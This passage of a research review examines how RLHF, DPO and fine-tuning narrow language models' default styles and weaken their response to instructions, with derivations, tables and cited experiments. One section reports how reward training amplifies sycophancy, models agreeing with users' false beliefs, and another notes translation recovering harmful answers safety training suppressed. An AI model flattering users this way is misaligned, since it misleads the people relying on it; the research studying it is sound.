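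Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for this bias in model activations. They had Qwen3.5-9B reflect on the same conversations from the user's side and from the assistant's, and took the difference in activations as a "user" direction. This direction pointed away from most of the 20 assistant-like traits they checked, especially being accommodating, rational and cooperative, although the relationships were modest.

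Steering along this direction made messages shorter and more casual, and worked better than prompting the model for a user-like message. But the steered model exaggerated the user's habits, by an average of 17.9 percentage points in tutoring conversations. It also predicted that the user would give up in more conversations (67% at the strongest setting, compared with 48%), though it was no better at predicting when. The bias can therefore be detected in the activations, but steering against it does not make the model imitate a user realistically.

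Models differ from people in how they choose goals as well as in tone. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a potion-making game where players chose their own goals. The people gradually explored the options and differed from one another, while most models kept repeating one solution or performed surprisingly badly. Telling GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that they were university students taking part in an experiment helped only a little.

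### Advice that always reassures

Someone asking for personal advice might need comfort, a challenge or practical steps. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from three commercial models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) with popular human replies to 1,280 situations described on Reddit. A language model sorted the replies into five approaches. Constructive reassurance made up 46.2% of the human replies and between 91.3% and 99.8% of the models'. The effective number of approaches, a measure of variety, was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models.

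The prompts didn't ask for any particular approach, so this "persona collapse" is a narrow default and not yet a steerability failure. A further experiment with the 7B version of Olmo 3 comes closer to testing steerability. In only 7.9% of situations that called for a constructive challenge did at least one of the model's six attempts contain one. The rate rose to 21.7% in a set of 77 situations when the model was given scores for how challenging the human reply was and how well it supported the person's own judgment. Providing these scores is different from directly telling the model to be blunt, but the result shows that some information about the desired approach helps, though often not enough.

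The model also seemed to have information that it didn't act on. A simple classifier using its activations from just before it replied identified 75% of the situations that called for a challenge, but only 5% of the replies offered a constructive one. This looks like a "won't" failure, though much of the signal was already available from the words of the post, and a classifier can find a pattern that the model never uses.

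The share of reassuring replies in Olmo 3 rose from 26.9% in the base model to 70.2% after SFT and 78.2% after DPO, then fell to 74.0% in the final model. Most of the increase happened during SFT, before any preference training. The stages differed in both data and method, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

A narrow default can persist partly because the obvious alternatives are worse. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the model on human replies, its range of approaches became as wide as people's, but most of its challenges became cynical. Raters with experience of giving advice ranked the original model higher about three-quarters of the time.

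### The pull of the default assistant

Developers train chat models to play a polite, competent and reassuring character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tried to locate this character among others. They asked three open models to play 275 roles, from editors and lawyers to ghosts and sea monsters, averaged the activations for each role, and looked for the directions along which these averages varied most.

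The main direction was very similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters towards the other. The default assistant was only 3% of the full range from the evaluators' end. On the next nine directions it was much nearer the middle. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default assistant and the average role, and this axis runs close to the main direction. Traits such as flippancy and bitterness lie far from the assistant, which fits the difficulty of getting models to play rude customers.

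Models do not always fully adopt even roles close to the assistant. When told to be a lawyer or a software debugger, the models usually took on the job but kept identifying themselves as AI. After some steering away from the assistant, Qwen3 32B introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with more than ten years of experience. Stronger steering turned this ordinary person into an exaggerated one who talked about praying to the god of the code, much as it had exaggerated the simulated users.

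The axis comes only partly from post-training. When the researchers added it to the activations of two base models, the models' descriptions of themselves shifted towards helpful human types such as therapists and consultants. The explanations based on stereotyped text and a strong default character therefore overlap. Ordinary writing links being helpful with being patient and supportive, and post-training selects a character who has all of these traits. A request for a helpful but impatient assistant would conflict with both the link in ordinary writing and the character selected by post-training.

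However, the models do not stay firmly in the assistant character. Emotional conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away from it without anyone asking for a new persona, and so did requests to write in a particular voice. Their position relative to the assistant depended much more on the latest message than on their previous position. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to the assistant. Because they discarded answers that didn't express the requested role, their map shows where successful roles lie in relation to the assistant but not how often such requests fail.

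## How optimising a reward turns small preferences into near-certainties

In Kumar and colleagues' comparison of personal advice, commercial models offered constructive reassurance about twice as often as people did. Even a slight preference for reassurance among raters could produce a gap this large, because the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective may still reassure almost everyone.

### Deriving the optimum

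For one prompt x, the RLHF objective with its KL penalty is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

To find the distribution that maximises it, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting that into the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

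$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\right)$$

Z(x) does not depend on the model being trained. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. In the optimal model, an answer's probability is therefore proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β).

Dividing the probabilities of two answers, A and B, removes Z(x) and gives their odds:

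$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

These odds change exponentially with the difference in reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, illustrate this with a β of 0.001, which they describe as a common setting. If A and B start out equally likely and A's reward is just 0.1 higher, A ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely as B.

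If A and B have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 at every β, so the odds between them are the same as in the reference model. Lowering β lets the model move further from the reference model, but it doesn't make the rarer of two answers with equal reward any more likely relative to the other.

### From a 60% preference to 98% of answers

Suppose 60% of raters prefer style A to style B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward model that fits their choices exactly scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5. Reward training then multiplies the odds of A to B by 1.5^(1/β). If the two styles start out equally likely, A appears in 60% of answers at β = 1, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1, and A appears in 98% of answers.

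The table gives A's share of answers for this case and two others.

| β | Equal starting odds, 60% prefer A | Starting odds 9 to 1 against A, 60% prefer A | Starting odds 9 to 1 for A, raters indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 86.5% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 90% |

When the reference model disfavours A, the trained model favours A, the style raters prefer, only if β is below about 0.18 (ln 1.5 divided by ln 9). At that value the two styles are equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues saw such a switch in a simulation. They calculated that a higher-scoring but initially less likely answer would become the more likely one at a β of about 0.13, and it did so somewhere between 0.15 and 0.10.

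When raters are indifferent, A keeps its 90% share at every β. A habit learned in supervised fine-tuning can therefore survive any amount of reward training if raters don't penalise it.

### Preference collapse and its sources

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that if a share p of raters prefers answer y to one alternative, the optimal model gives y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × p^(1/β). With equal starting odds and β = 0.1, an answer that 80% of raters prefer appears 99.9999% of the time.

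Slocum and colleagues attribute the lost variety to the KL penalty because its single coefficient, β, sets both how strongly training favours text that is likely under the reference model and how strongly it favours variety. A developer who lowers β to weaken the reference model's influence therefore loses variety too. Some penalty is still needed to preserve variety. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that without any penalty the optimal model gives only the top-scoring answer, even if raters split 51 to 49.

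Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to synonyms. They say that even when a person has no strong preference between two words, the optimal model will pick one nearly every time. Whether it does depends on the strength of the preference and on β. A word preferred 51% of the time appears in 60% of answers at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01, but complete indifference leaves the reference model's odds unchanged.

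Xiao and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the reference model. They want a model to give each answer in proportion to the share of raters who prefer it, and the standard objective achieves this only if β is 1 and the reference model is evenly balanced. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, but the reference model favours B by 99 to 1, the trained model gives A only 1.5% of the time at β = 1. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences practically vanish.

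Xiao and colleagues tested whether reference models are that lopsided by generating random pairs of answers with versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually gave one answer in a pair nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. But these are probabilities of exact texts, and the researchers suspect that length explains much of the imbalance, since every extra token lowers a text's probability. Twenty extra tokens with a probability of one half each make a text about a million times less likely, even if the model writes long answers as often as short ones.

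A style's probability is the total probability of all the texts written in it. Training multiplies the odds between two styles by the ratio of their average values of exp(r/β), taken over the reference model's answers in each style. At a low β, the highest-scoring answers dominate these averages, so a style can take over because a few of its texts score very highly. Suppose every answer in style A scores 1, while 90% of answers in style B score 0 and the other 10% score 2. At β = 1, training favours A, which has the higher average score. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of B over A by about 2,200, because the few B answers that score 2 outweigh all the others.

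GX-Chen and colleagues draw the broadest conclusion, arguing that under common settings the objective's best solution is itself concentrated on one kind of answer. More computing power, better data or a better algorithm would therefore only help training reach that solution more reliably. Their phrase "designed to mode collapse" slightly overstates their result, because they also show that the same objective can have a varied optimum when β is larger.

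### A feedback loop between equally good answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the problem in the reward term, before any KL penalty. They analyse a model that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes and learns by small steps of gradient ascent. For outcomes i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j,

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

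where t is training time and a, the advantage, is an outcome's reward minus the model's current average reward. The probabilities appear on the right because a model practises common outcomes more often and so receives more updates for them.

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another correct answer 30% of the time, and wrong answers the remaining 20%. Correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. The right-hand side is then 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.04, which is positive, so the more common correct answer becomes even more likely relative to the other, although both earn the same reward.

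Sinha and colleagues describe this lead as growing exponentially until one outcome has taken over, which is too strong for equally good answers. Once wrong answers have fallen to 1% and the correct ones are at, say, 65% and 34%, the lead grows at a rate of only 0.003. If every answer were correct, all advantages would be zero and the probabilities would not change. Sinha and colleagues also say that the equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, but the objective they analyse has no KL term, and adding one pulls the odds of equally good answers back towards the reference model's.

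Their grid experiment suggests that the loop can still have a strong effect. A program earned the same reward for reaching either of two goals, one by 35 possible routes and the other by 7. After standard training, nearly every attempt ended at the 35-route goal, even with an added bonus for random behaviour. Choosing evenly among the 42 routes would have sent only 83% of attempts there.

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, an earlier forum post, also attributes the collapse to the way training applies its updates. In its example, a model chooses between pizza and cookies, and cookies earn a slightly higher reward. PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, keeps pushing the model towards cookies without limit. Under the post's alternative update rule, the model settles at 73% cookies and 27% pizza.

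### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong, gives a concrete case of a small preference growing in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, let g equal 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that corrects it. With β as the strength of the penalty (they use the inverse), the change in the rate of agreement is

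$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

Agreement becomes more common exactly when the reference model's agreeing answers have a higher average exp(r/β) than its corrections. If the penalty is strong, comparing the average rewards is enough.

To measure how often this happens, they took factual questions and added a false belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and on those prompts training would push the model towards agreeing with the false belief.

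When best-of-N sampling used the reward as the score, agreement became more common as N grew on prompts where the reward favoured it, and less common on the others. This is good evidence that the direction of the reward gap predicts whether agreement rises or falls. A model trained with PPO also agreed more often than its SFT version, although that comparison covers the whole training process, not just the reward gap.

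The final rate of agreement also depends on the starting rate. With a reward advantage of 0.4 for agreement and β = 0.1, the odds of agreement rise about 55-fold. A model that initially agreed 20% of the time would end up agreeing 93% of the time, but one that started at 0.1% would reach only 5%. Optimisation amplifies a bias already in the ratings, and the same arithmetic would apply to typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text.

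### How small β is in practice

The formula helps explain why a model ignores an instruction only if four other conditions hold. The β that developers use must be small relative to the scale of their rewards, and training must come close to the optimum. Answers that are rare at the optimum must be practically impossible to obtain. Finally, the model must keep its default style even when told to stop using it.

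Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and many recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty. But a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because β affects the optimum only through the ratio r/β. Halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. The worked examples assume that the reward gap equals the raters' log-odds, but in real reward models the two often don't match closely. Xiao and colleagues accept that β may then be useful for correcting the scale of the rewards. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the best β depended on the reward model. Lowering β caused large drops in overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, while performance held up better with a 70-billion-parameter one.

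Experiments that change only β avoid this problem of scale. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising β from 0.05 to 0.075 made the outputs more diverse but lowered their quality scores. The contrast was starker in *SuperHF* (2023), which used a method based on repeated supervised training. With no KL penalty, the model earned the highest rewards, and its completions were very similar to one another. With a coefficient of 0.35, its rewards were slightly lower, and its completions were almost as varied as the base model's. A weaker penalty seems to reduce variety, but we can't determine from β alone by how much in a commercial model.

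### Whether training reaches the optimum

Real training often misses the optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, compared it with PPO on a task that rewarded positive sentiment. DPO reached a higher reward at the same KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Since the two methods have the same objective, PPO must have missed the optimum.

DPO has problems of its own. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that RLHF and DPO can both recover the optimum under ideal conditions, but can diverge when the models are not flexible enough to represent it. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves that DPO can converge to a different solution from RLHF. Developers may also stop training early, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the bias without removing it.

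An imperfectly trained model can be more concentrated on one answer than the optimum is, as GX-Chen and colleagues' simplest experiment showed. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The optimum keeps the two numbers at the reference model's odds, whatever the value of β. But across several values of β and repeated runs, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. In most runs that number was 1, which the untrained model already favoured, but not in all of them. Runs that start from the same model and end on different numbers can't all have reached the same optimum. A feedback loop like the one Sinha and colleagues describe, set off by chance early in training, fits this result better than convergence to the optimum.

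Reward optimisation can't explain all of the narrowing, because some of it happens earlier. In Jang and colleagues' tests of OLMo 2, about two-fifths of the total drift away from the requested distributions came during supervised fine-tuning, so the reward stages started from a model that was already lopsided.

### Rare answers that still have some probability

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. Its proof assumes a reference model that gives every possible answer some probability. The optimal model multiplies each of these probabilities by a positive exponential factor, so none of them becomes zero.

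The proof is correct, but it doesn't guarantee variety that a user could notice. In the 80/20 example from Slocum and colleagues, the minority answer has a probability of about one in a million, so someone who asks the question a hundred times will almost certainly never see it. GX-Chen and colleagues use a more practical standard, counting a distribution as varied only if all the high-reward answers have a high probability.

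### Why a narrow default need not block instructions

The mathematics does not imply that a model with a narrow default style will ignore instructions to write differently. Every term in the formula for the optimum depends on the prompt x, so adding "write in style B" creates a different prompt with its own reference probabilities, rewards and optimum.

Suppose that without an instruction the model uses style A 98% of the time, as in the example with β = 0.1. When a user asks for style B, the reference model already produces B with odds of 9 to 1, because SFT trained it to follow instructions. If 80% of raters also prefer the answer that follows the instruction, reward training multiplies those odds by 4¹⁰, through the same exponential that narrowed the default, and the model uses B practically every time.

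If the reward model instead keeps its 60% preference for A regardless of the instruction, B's share falls from 90% to 13.5%, so the model usually fails to follow the user's request. This failure occurs only if the reward favours A even when the user has asked for B. A small β amplifies this error but does not cause it.

Claude Opus 4.6's use of em dashes in Freeburg's essays showed that a model can have a strong default and still comply fully when asked to depart from it. But the formula treats each prompt as if developers could train the model on it separately. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training that favours A on thousands of ordinary prompts could also make the model favour A on the few that ask for B. The mathematics neither predicts nor rules out this effect, so testing for it requires an experiment such as Dierking and colleagues', which steers models with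 explicit prompts.

### Changing the objective

If the objective causes the loss of variety, changing it should restore variety. Researchers have tried several changes and measured variety, quality and fit to raters' preferences, but they did not test whether a model adopts a style on request.

Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into its two parts. In their method, Soft Preference Learning, a coefficient α rewards variety, and β now only controls how strongly training favours text that the reference model finds likely. The optimum becomes

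$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, if raters prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time and the reference model gives both equal odds, the trained model chooses A 60% of the time. If raters are indifferent and the reference model favours A by 9 to 1, A's share falls from 90% to about 55%. The effect resembles raising the temperature, but it applies to whole texts rather than single tokens, so the best texts remain the most likely.

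Mistral-7B models trained with Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than DPO models sampled at higher temperatures, on all nine combinations of a quality measure and a diversity measure. Against a wider set of sampling methods, including top-k and top-p, Soft Preference Learning was best on six of the nine. Quality still fell as diversity rose, and the best results came from settings well below α = 1. With 128 attempts per problem, the method did 10% better than standard DPO on hard school maths problems, but DPO did better on easy and medium ones, where the most likely approach usually works.

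GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards, in a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer and picks one good answer z that the reference model finds likely. Every other answer y above the threshold then gets the reward

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Putting this into the formula for the optimum cancels π_ref(y), so all good answers become equally likely. If the reference model favours one of two good answers by 9 to 1 and β is 0.1, a bonus of only 0.22 for the rarer answer makes them equally likely. In many MARA runs on the task with the numbers 1 and 2, the model learned to give both almost equally often, without making more errors.

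Open-ended writing was harder. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts and tested it on creative questions. GRPO and RLOO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, and the forward version of MARA measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

| Training | Reward from a separate model | Semantic diversity | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
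| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The counts of distinct answers have a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward version shows a noticeable gain. Semantic diversity stayed below the untrained model's under every method. One reason may be that MARA equalises the probabilities of individual texts, and many different texts can express the same idea. MARA also treats every score above the threshold as correct, so a strange text that scores well by mistake receives a large bonus for being unlikely.

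Inverse probability scaling, proposed by Sinha and colleagues, targets the feedback loop. The model attempts a problem several times, and the developer divides each attempt's reward by the share of attempts that reached the same outcome. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts give one correct answer and 4 give another, and each correct attempt starts with a reward of 1. After scaling, each of the 12 receives 1.33 and each of the 4 receives 4. Each answer's total reward is then 16, so the more common answer no longer has an advantage.

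They tested the method with Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with a known list of valid solutions. Compared with GRPO, it raised the share of solutions that the model found from 16% to 44% for cause-and-effect diagrams, from 32% to 90% for block structures, and from 10% to 61% for logical expressions. These gains are much larger than MARA's in creative writing, but the puzzles are a much easier setting because a program can tell when two outcomes are the same. The results for the diagrams ranged from 18% to 44%, depending on the group size and a cap on the scaling. The theory also assumes that rewards are never negative, whereas the scores of a reward model fitted to comparisons have no natural zero.

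Another option is to replace the KL divergence with a different measure of distance. Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, report that this improved results on maths and database queries, both on single attempts and in the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Xiao and colleagues prove that no divergence in the same broad family stops the reference model from influencing how well answers match raters' preferences. These findings can both be true because a model can find more correct solutions without matching raters' preferences.

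Xiao and colleagues' remedy drops the reference model and rewards entropy directly, so that the optimum matches the reward model's preferences. Applied to all possible text, it made OPT-1.3B's output unnatural, and one Llama-2-7B answer was just the word "thank" repeated. A modified version applies the entropy reward only to text that is reasonably likely under the reference model. At β = 1, it reduced Llama-2-7B's mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57, but it also made the model's answers less varied, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79.

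## Whether training also weakens the response to explicit instructions

To test whether training makes explicit requests less effective, as well as narrowing a model's default answers, researchers have compared released base models with their chat versions and deliberately trained models to favour one side of a disagreement.

### Adapting to examples

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) distinguish capability elicitation from in-context steerability. In capability elicitation, information in the prompt brings out something the model can already do. For example, three translated sentences make it clear that the user wants another one translated. In-context steerability is the model's ability to depart from its usual expectations because of new information in the prompt, such as how a particular person answers survey questions or writes emails.

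They assembled more than 90 tasks that need this second ability. In a typical task, the prompt contains several of a person's answers and the model predicts the next one. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used the best of three prompt formats for each chat version.

| Accuracy of the chat version | Worse | No significant difference | Better |
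|---|---|---|---|
| Steering tasks (76 comparisons) | 35 | 33 | 7 |
| General ability tests (24 comparisons) | 2 | 13 | 8 |

Each row of the published counts omits one comparison. Two of the seven improvements came from predicting which chatbot answers a person would prefer, a task close to what chat training teaches.

Accuracy depends only on the model's top answer. Sorensen and colleagues also measured loss, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a person's next answer is "yes" with probability 0.7. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, although both are right 70% of the time.

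For Gemma and Qwen, the chat version had a higher loss than the base version in all 50 comparisons. On questions from the World Values Survey, Gemma's chat version was only slightly less accurate than its base version (40.4% against 42.1%), but its loss was 4.10 against 1.50. The chat models were not much worse at picking a person's most likely answer, so much of their higher loss came from overconfidence, as in the tests of random choice. These tasks steer the models mainly through examples, so they are only indirect evidence about explicit instructions.

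Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes, which they did not test. Instruction tuning may create expectations too strong for examples to override, concentrate too much on tasks with one right answer, or overfit models to particular benchmarks.

Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, is supervised fine-tuning of a base model on sequences that each describe a task and then give many examples in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs. For the first output, it has only the description, so the lowest loss comes from spreading probability over the valid answers in realistic proportions. For later outputs, it also learns to adjust its predictions based on the earlier examples. A fifth of the sequences omit the description.

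On datasets not used in training, Spectrum-Tuned models had a lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons. Their accuracy was better in three, the same in ten and worse in two, so the method mostly preserved the base models' steerability. The gain in variety was larger. In 22 tasks with checkable answers, the chat version of Gemma gave an average of 6.2 different valid answers in 100 attempts, while the Spectrum-Tuned version gave 40.5.

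However, the Spectrum-Tuned models often did not follow requirements such as "in five words", and they generally did worse than chat models on standard ability tests. A model can therefore adapt well to examples and still be poor at following precise instructions.

One comparison bears on the second suggested cause. A version trained only on ability tasks had the same average loss on the multiple-choice steering tasks as one trained on an equal amount of steering data, although its outputs were less varied. Tasks with a single right answer may therefore do little harm to steerability when the training text contains several examples. However, this version was trained on only 3,900 sequences, far fewer than an ordinary chat model.

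### Training towards one side of a disagreement

Released base and chat models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate a cause, so Dierking and colleagues changed only one thing. They trained models to favour one side of a disagreement about values. Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open, each with two reasonable answers. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. The questions cover six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's work on national cultures, each with two opposite poles.

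| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Question authority | Defer to leaders |
| Individualism | Put the group first | Put personal choice first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Stay flexible | Seek clear plans |
| Achievement | Value care and quality of life | Value competition and status |
| Time orientation | Look to the past and present | Work for future benefits |
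| Indulgence | Restrain pleasure | Enjoy life freely |

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole, which makes twelve runs. They applied SFT to Llama 3.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. All training used multiple-choice questions. They held back every question about work or family, and a third of the questions on the other five topics, for testing.

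A neutral prompt instructed the model to answer as it normally would. A steered prompt described one pole as a principle, with instructions to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer when steered toward each pole. A model that always gives the trained answer therefore scores zero, even though it complies with half of the steered prompts.

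The researchers also removed the options and had a language model rate free answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is balanced and 7 is full agreement with the pole in question. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 during SFT.

| Measure | Start | 48 updates | 1,314 updates | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free answers, neutral prompt: agreement with the trained pole | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 | 6.09 |
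| Free answers, steered to the opposite pole: agreement with that pole | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 5.12 |
| Multiple choice: steerable questions | 88% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The models' default answers changed faster than their compliance with opposing instructions. After 48 updates, free answers to neutral prompts had moved about three-quarters of the way to their final position nearer the trained pole, but compliance with instructions to argue the opposite had fallen by less than a third of its eventual drop. By the end, the models chose the trained answer on practically every neutral multiple-choice question. Instructions towards the trained pole remained effective throughout.

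The effects spread to topics that were not in the training data. On questions about work and on questions about family, the final models chose the trained pole by default 99% of the time, and only 1% of the questions were steerable. The models had therefore learned something that answers for one pole share across topics, which could be the value itself or their typical wording.

The multiple-choice test exaggerates how unresponsive the models became. At 1,314 updates, they picked the trained answer on almost every question, whichever pole the prompt required. When the same models answered in their own words, their answers still leaned towards the requested pole on average. GPT-4.1 mini stayed highly steerable in free answers for even longer, until the last two checkpoints, though this result is based on 75 answers per checkpoint.

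### Weaker penalties and divided raters

The DPO runs show most clearly that a model can develop a narrow default without losing most of its steerability. Every run ended with an almost completely one-sided default, but steerability and recognition of the matching answer both stayed above 80% with a strong penalty (β = 2) and fell below 25% with a weak one (β = 0.05). With a strong penalty, a developer could therefore get the desired default while keeping most of the model's response to instructions.

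The results for RLHF were less consistent. As the penalty weakened, the default's share of multiple-choice answers rose from 52% at β = 0.2 to 92% at β = 0.001, and steerability fell faster. In free answers, steerability depended on the length of training rather than on β, and some runs with stronger penalties ended with lower steerability. The average score for following instructions was 4.31 at β = 0.1 and 5.38 at β = 0.001. These scores are hard to interpret because some models had stopped answering properly. At β = 0.1, the judge accepted only 69% of free answers as valid.

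The researchers repeated the RLHF runs with simulated raters who disagreed. At β = 0.001, a 75/25 split gave a default of 93% for the majority's pole, almost the same as with unanimous raters, while a 55/45 split gave 70%. Some of this amplification occurred in the reward model, before the exponential reweighting. A reward model trained on a 75/25 split scored the majority's pole higher on almost every question. With a 55/45 split, it did so on about two-thirds of the held-out questions, close to the 70% default.

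### Recognition against steering

The recognition test separates "can't" failures, where the model can't tell which option matches the principle, from "won't" failures, where it can tell but doesn't choose that option. The test used the same principle, question and options as the steered prompt but asked only which option matched the principle. As with steering, the model had to answer correctly for both poles.

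In Llama's SFT runs, recognition fell from 76% to 11% and steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the matching answer, which the researchers define as a "can't" failure. On a smaller group, it recognised the matching answer but didn't give it when instructed to.

That label may be too strong, because a model that picks the trained answer regardless of the question will fail both tests even if it has the information needed to pass. Recognition also isn't necessary for steering. Before training, 88% of the questions were steerable and 76% were recognised, so at least 12% were steerable without being recognised.

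A replication with Pew survey questions, on which two demographic groups hold opposite majority views, gives a stronger reason for doubt. On political questions, training towards one group reduced steerability from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a fall in recognition can't explain the loss. Religious questions followed the same pattern, though only 50 were available for testing.

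### Repairing the response without changing the default

Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama SFT models on recognition questions alone, with correct answers for both poles. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on held-out questions. Recognition ended at 94% and steerability at 95%, and the models still chose the trained pole on 90% of neutral prompts.

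The default stayed at 92% or more in ten of the twelve runs, but fell to 35% in the run trained towards the past and present. The average instruction-following score for free answers also recovered, rising to 6.63, above the original 6.28. However, this average leaves out invalid answers, and one of the twelve models gave valid answers only 21% of the time.

The quick recovery suggests that training had made the opposite view inaccessible without erasing it. Relearning it from nothing would probably have taken longer, and the models could still argue for that view to some extent in their free answers. But the repair also taught the models something, because recognition ended well above its original 76%. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the improvement may be transfer between closely related tasks. They also did not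 compare the recovery time with the time an untrained model would need to learn the recognition task.

Changing the prompt without further training is a better test of whether an ability has survived. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* proposes that a model infers its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. Because that data is mostly English, translating a prompt into another language makes it less similar to the data. Translation recovered some in-context learning that instruction tuning had seemed to remove. It also recovered harmful answers that safety training had suppressed, so an ability that training has only made harder to access may be one the developer wanted to remove.

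Researchers can also look for the missing information inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a version of Olmo 3 through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy at recalling information from its prompt fell from 59% to 51%, but a probe's accuracy at detecting that information showed no detectable trend. This is consistent with the information still being present but the model being less able to use it, though it doesn't prove that the information was unchanged.

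Retraining can also restore much of the ability that chat models have lost. When Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to chat models instead of base models, the chat models' average loss on multiple-choice steering tasks fell from 2.62 to 1.08 times that of the standard Spectrum-Tuned models. The retraining used 38,800 sequences, so the chat models may have relearned the ability instead of regaining access to it.

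### Stance-distribution matching
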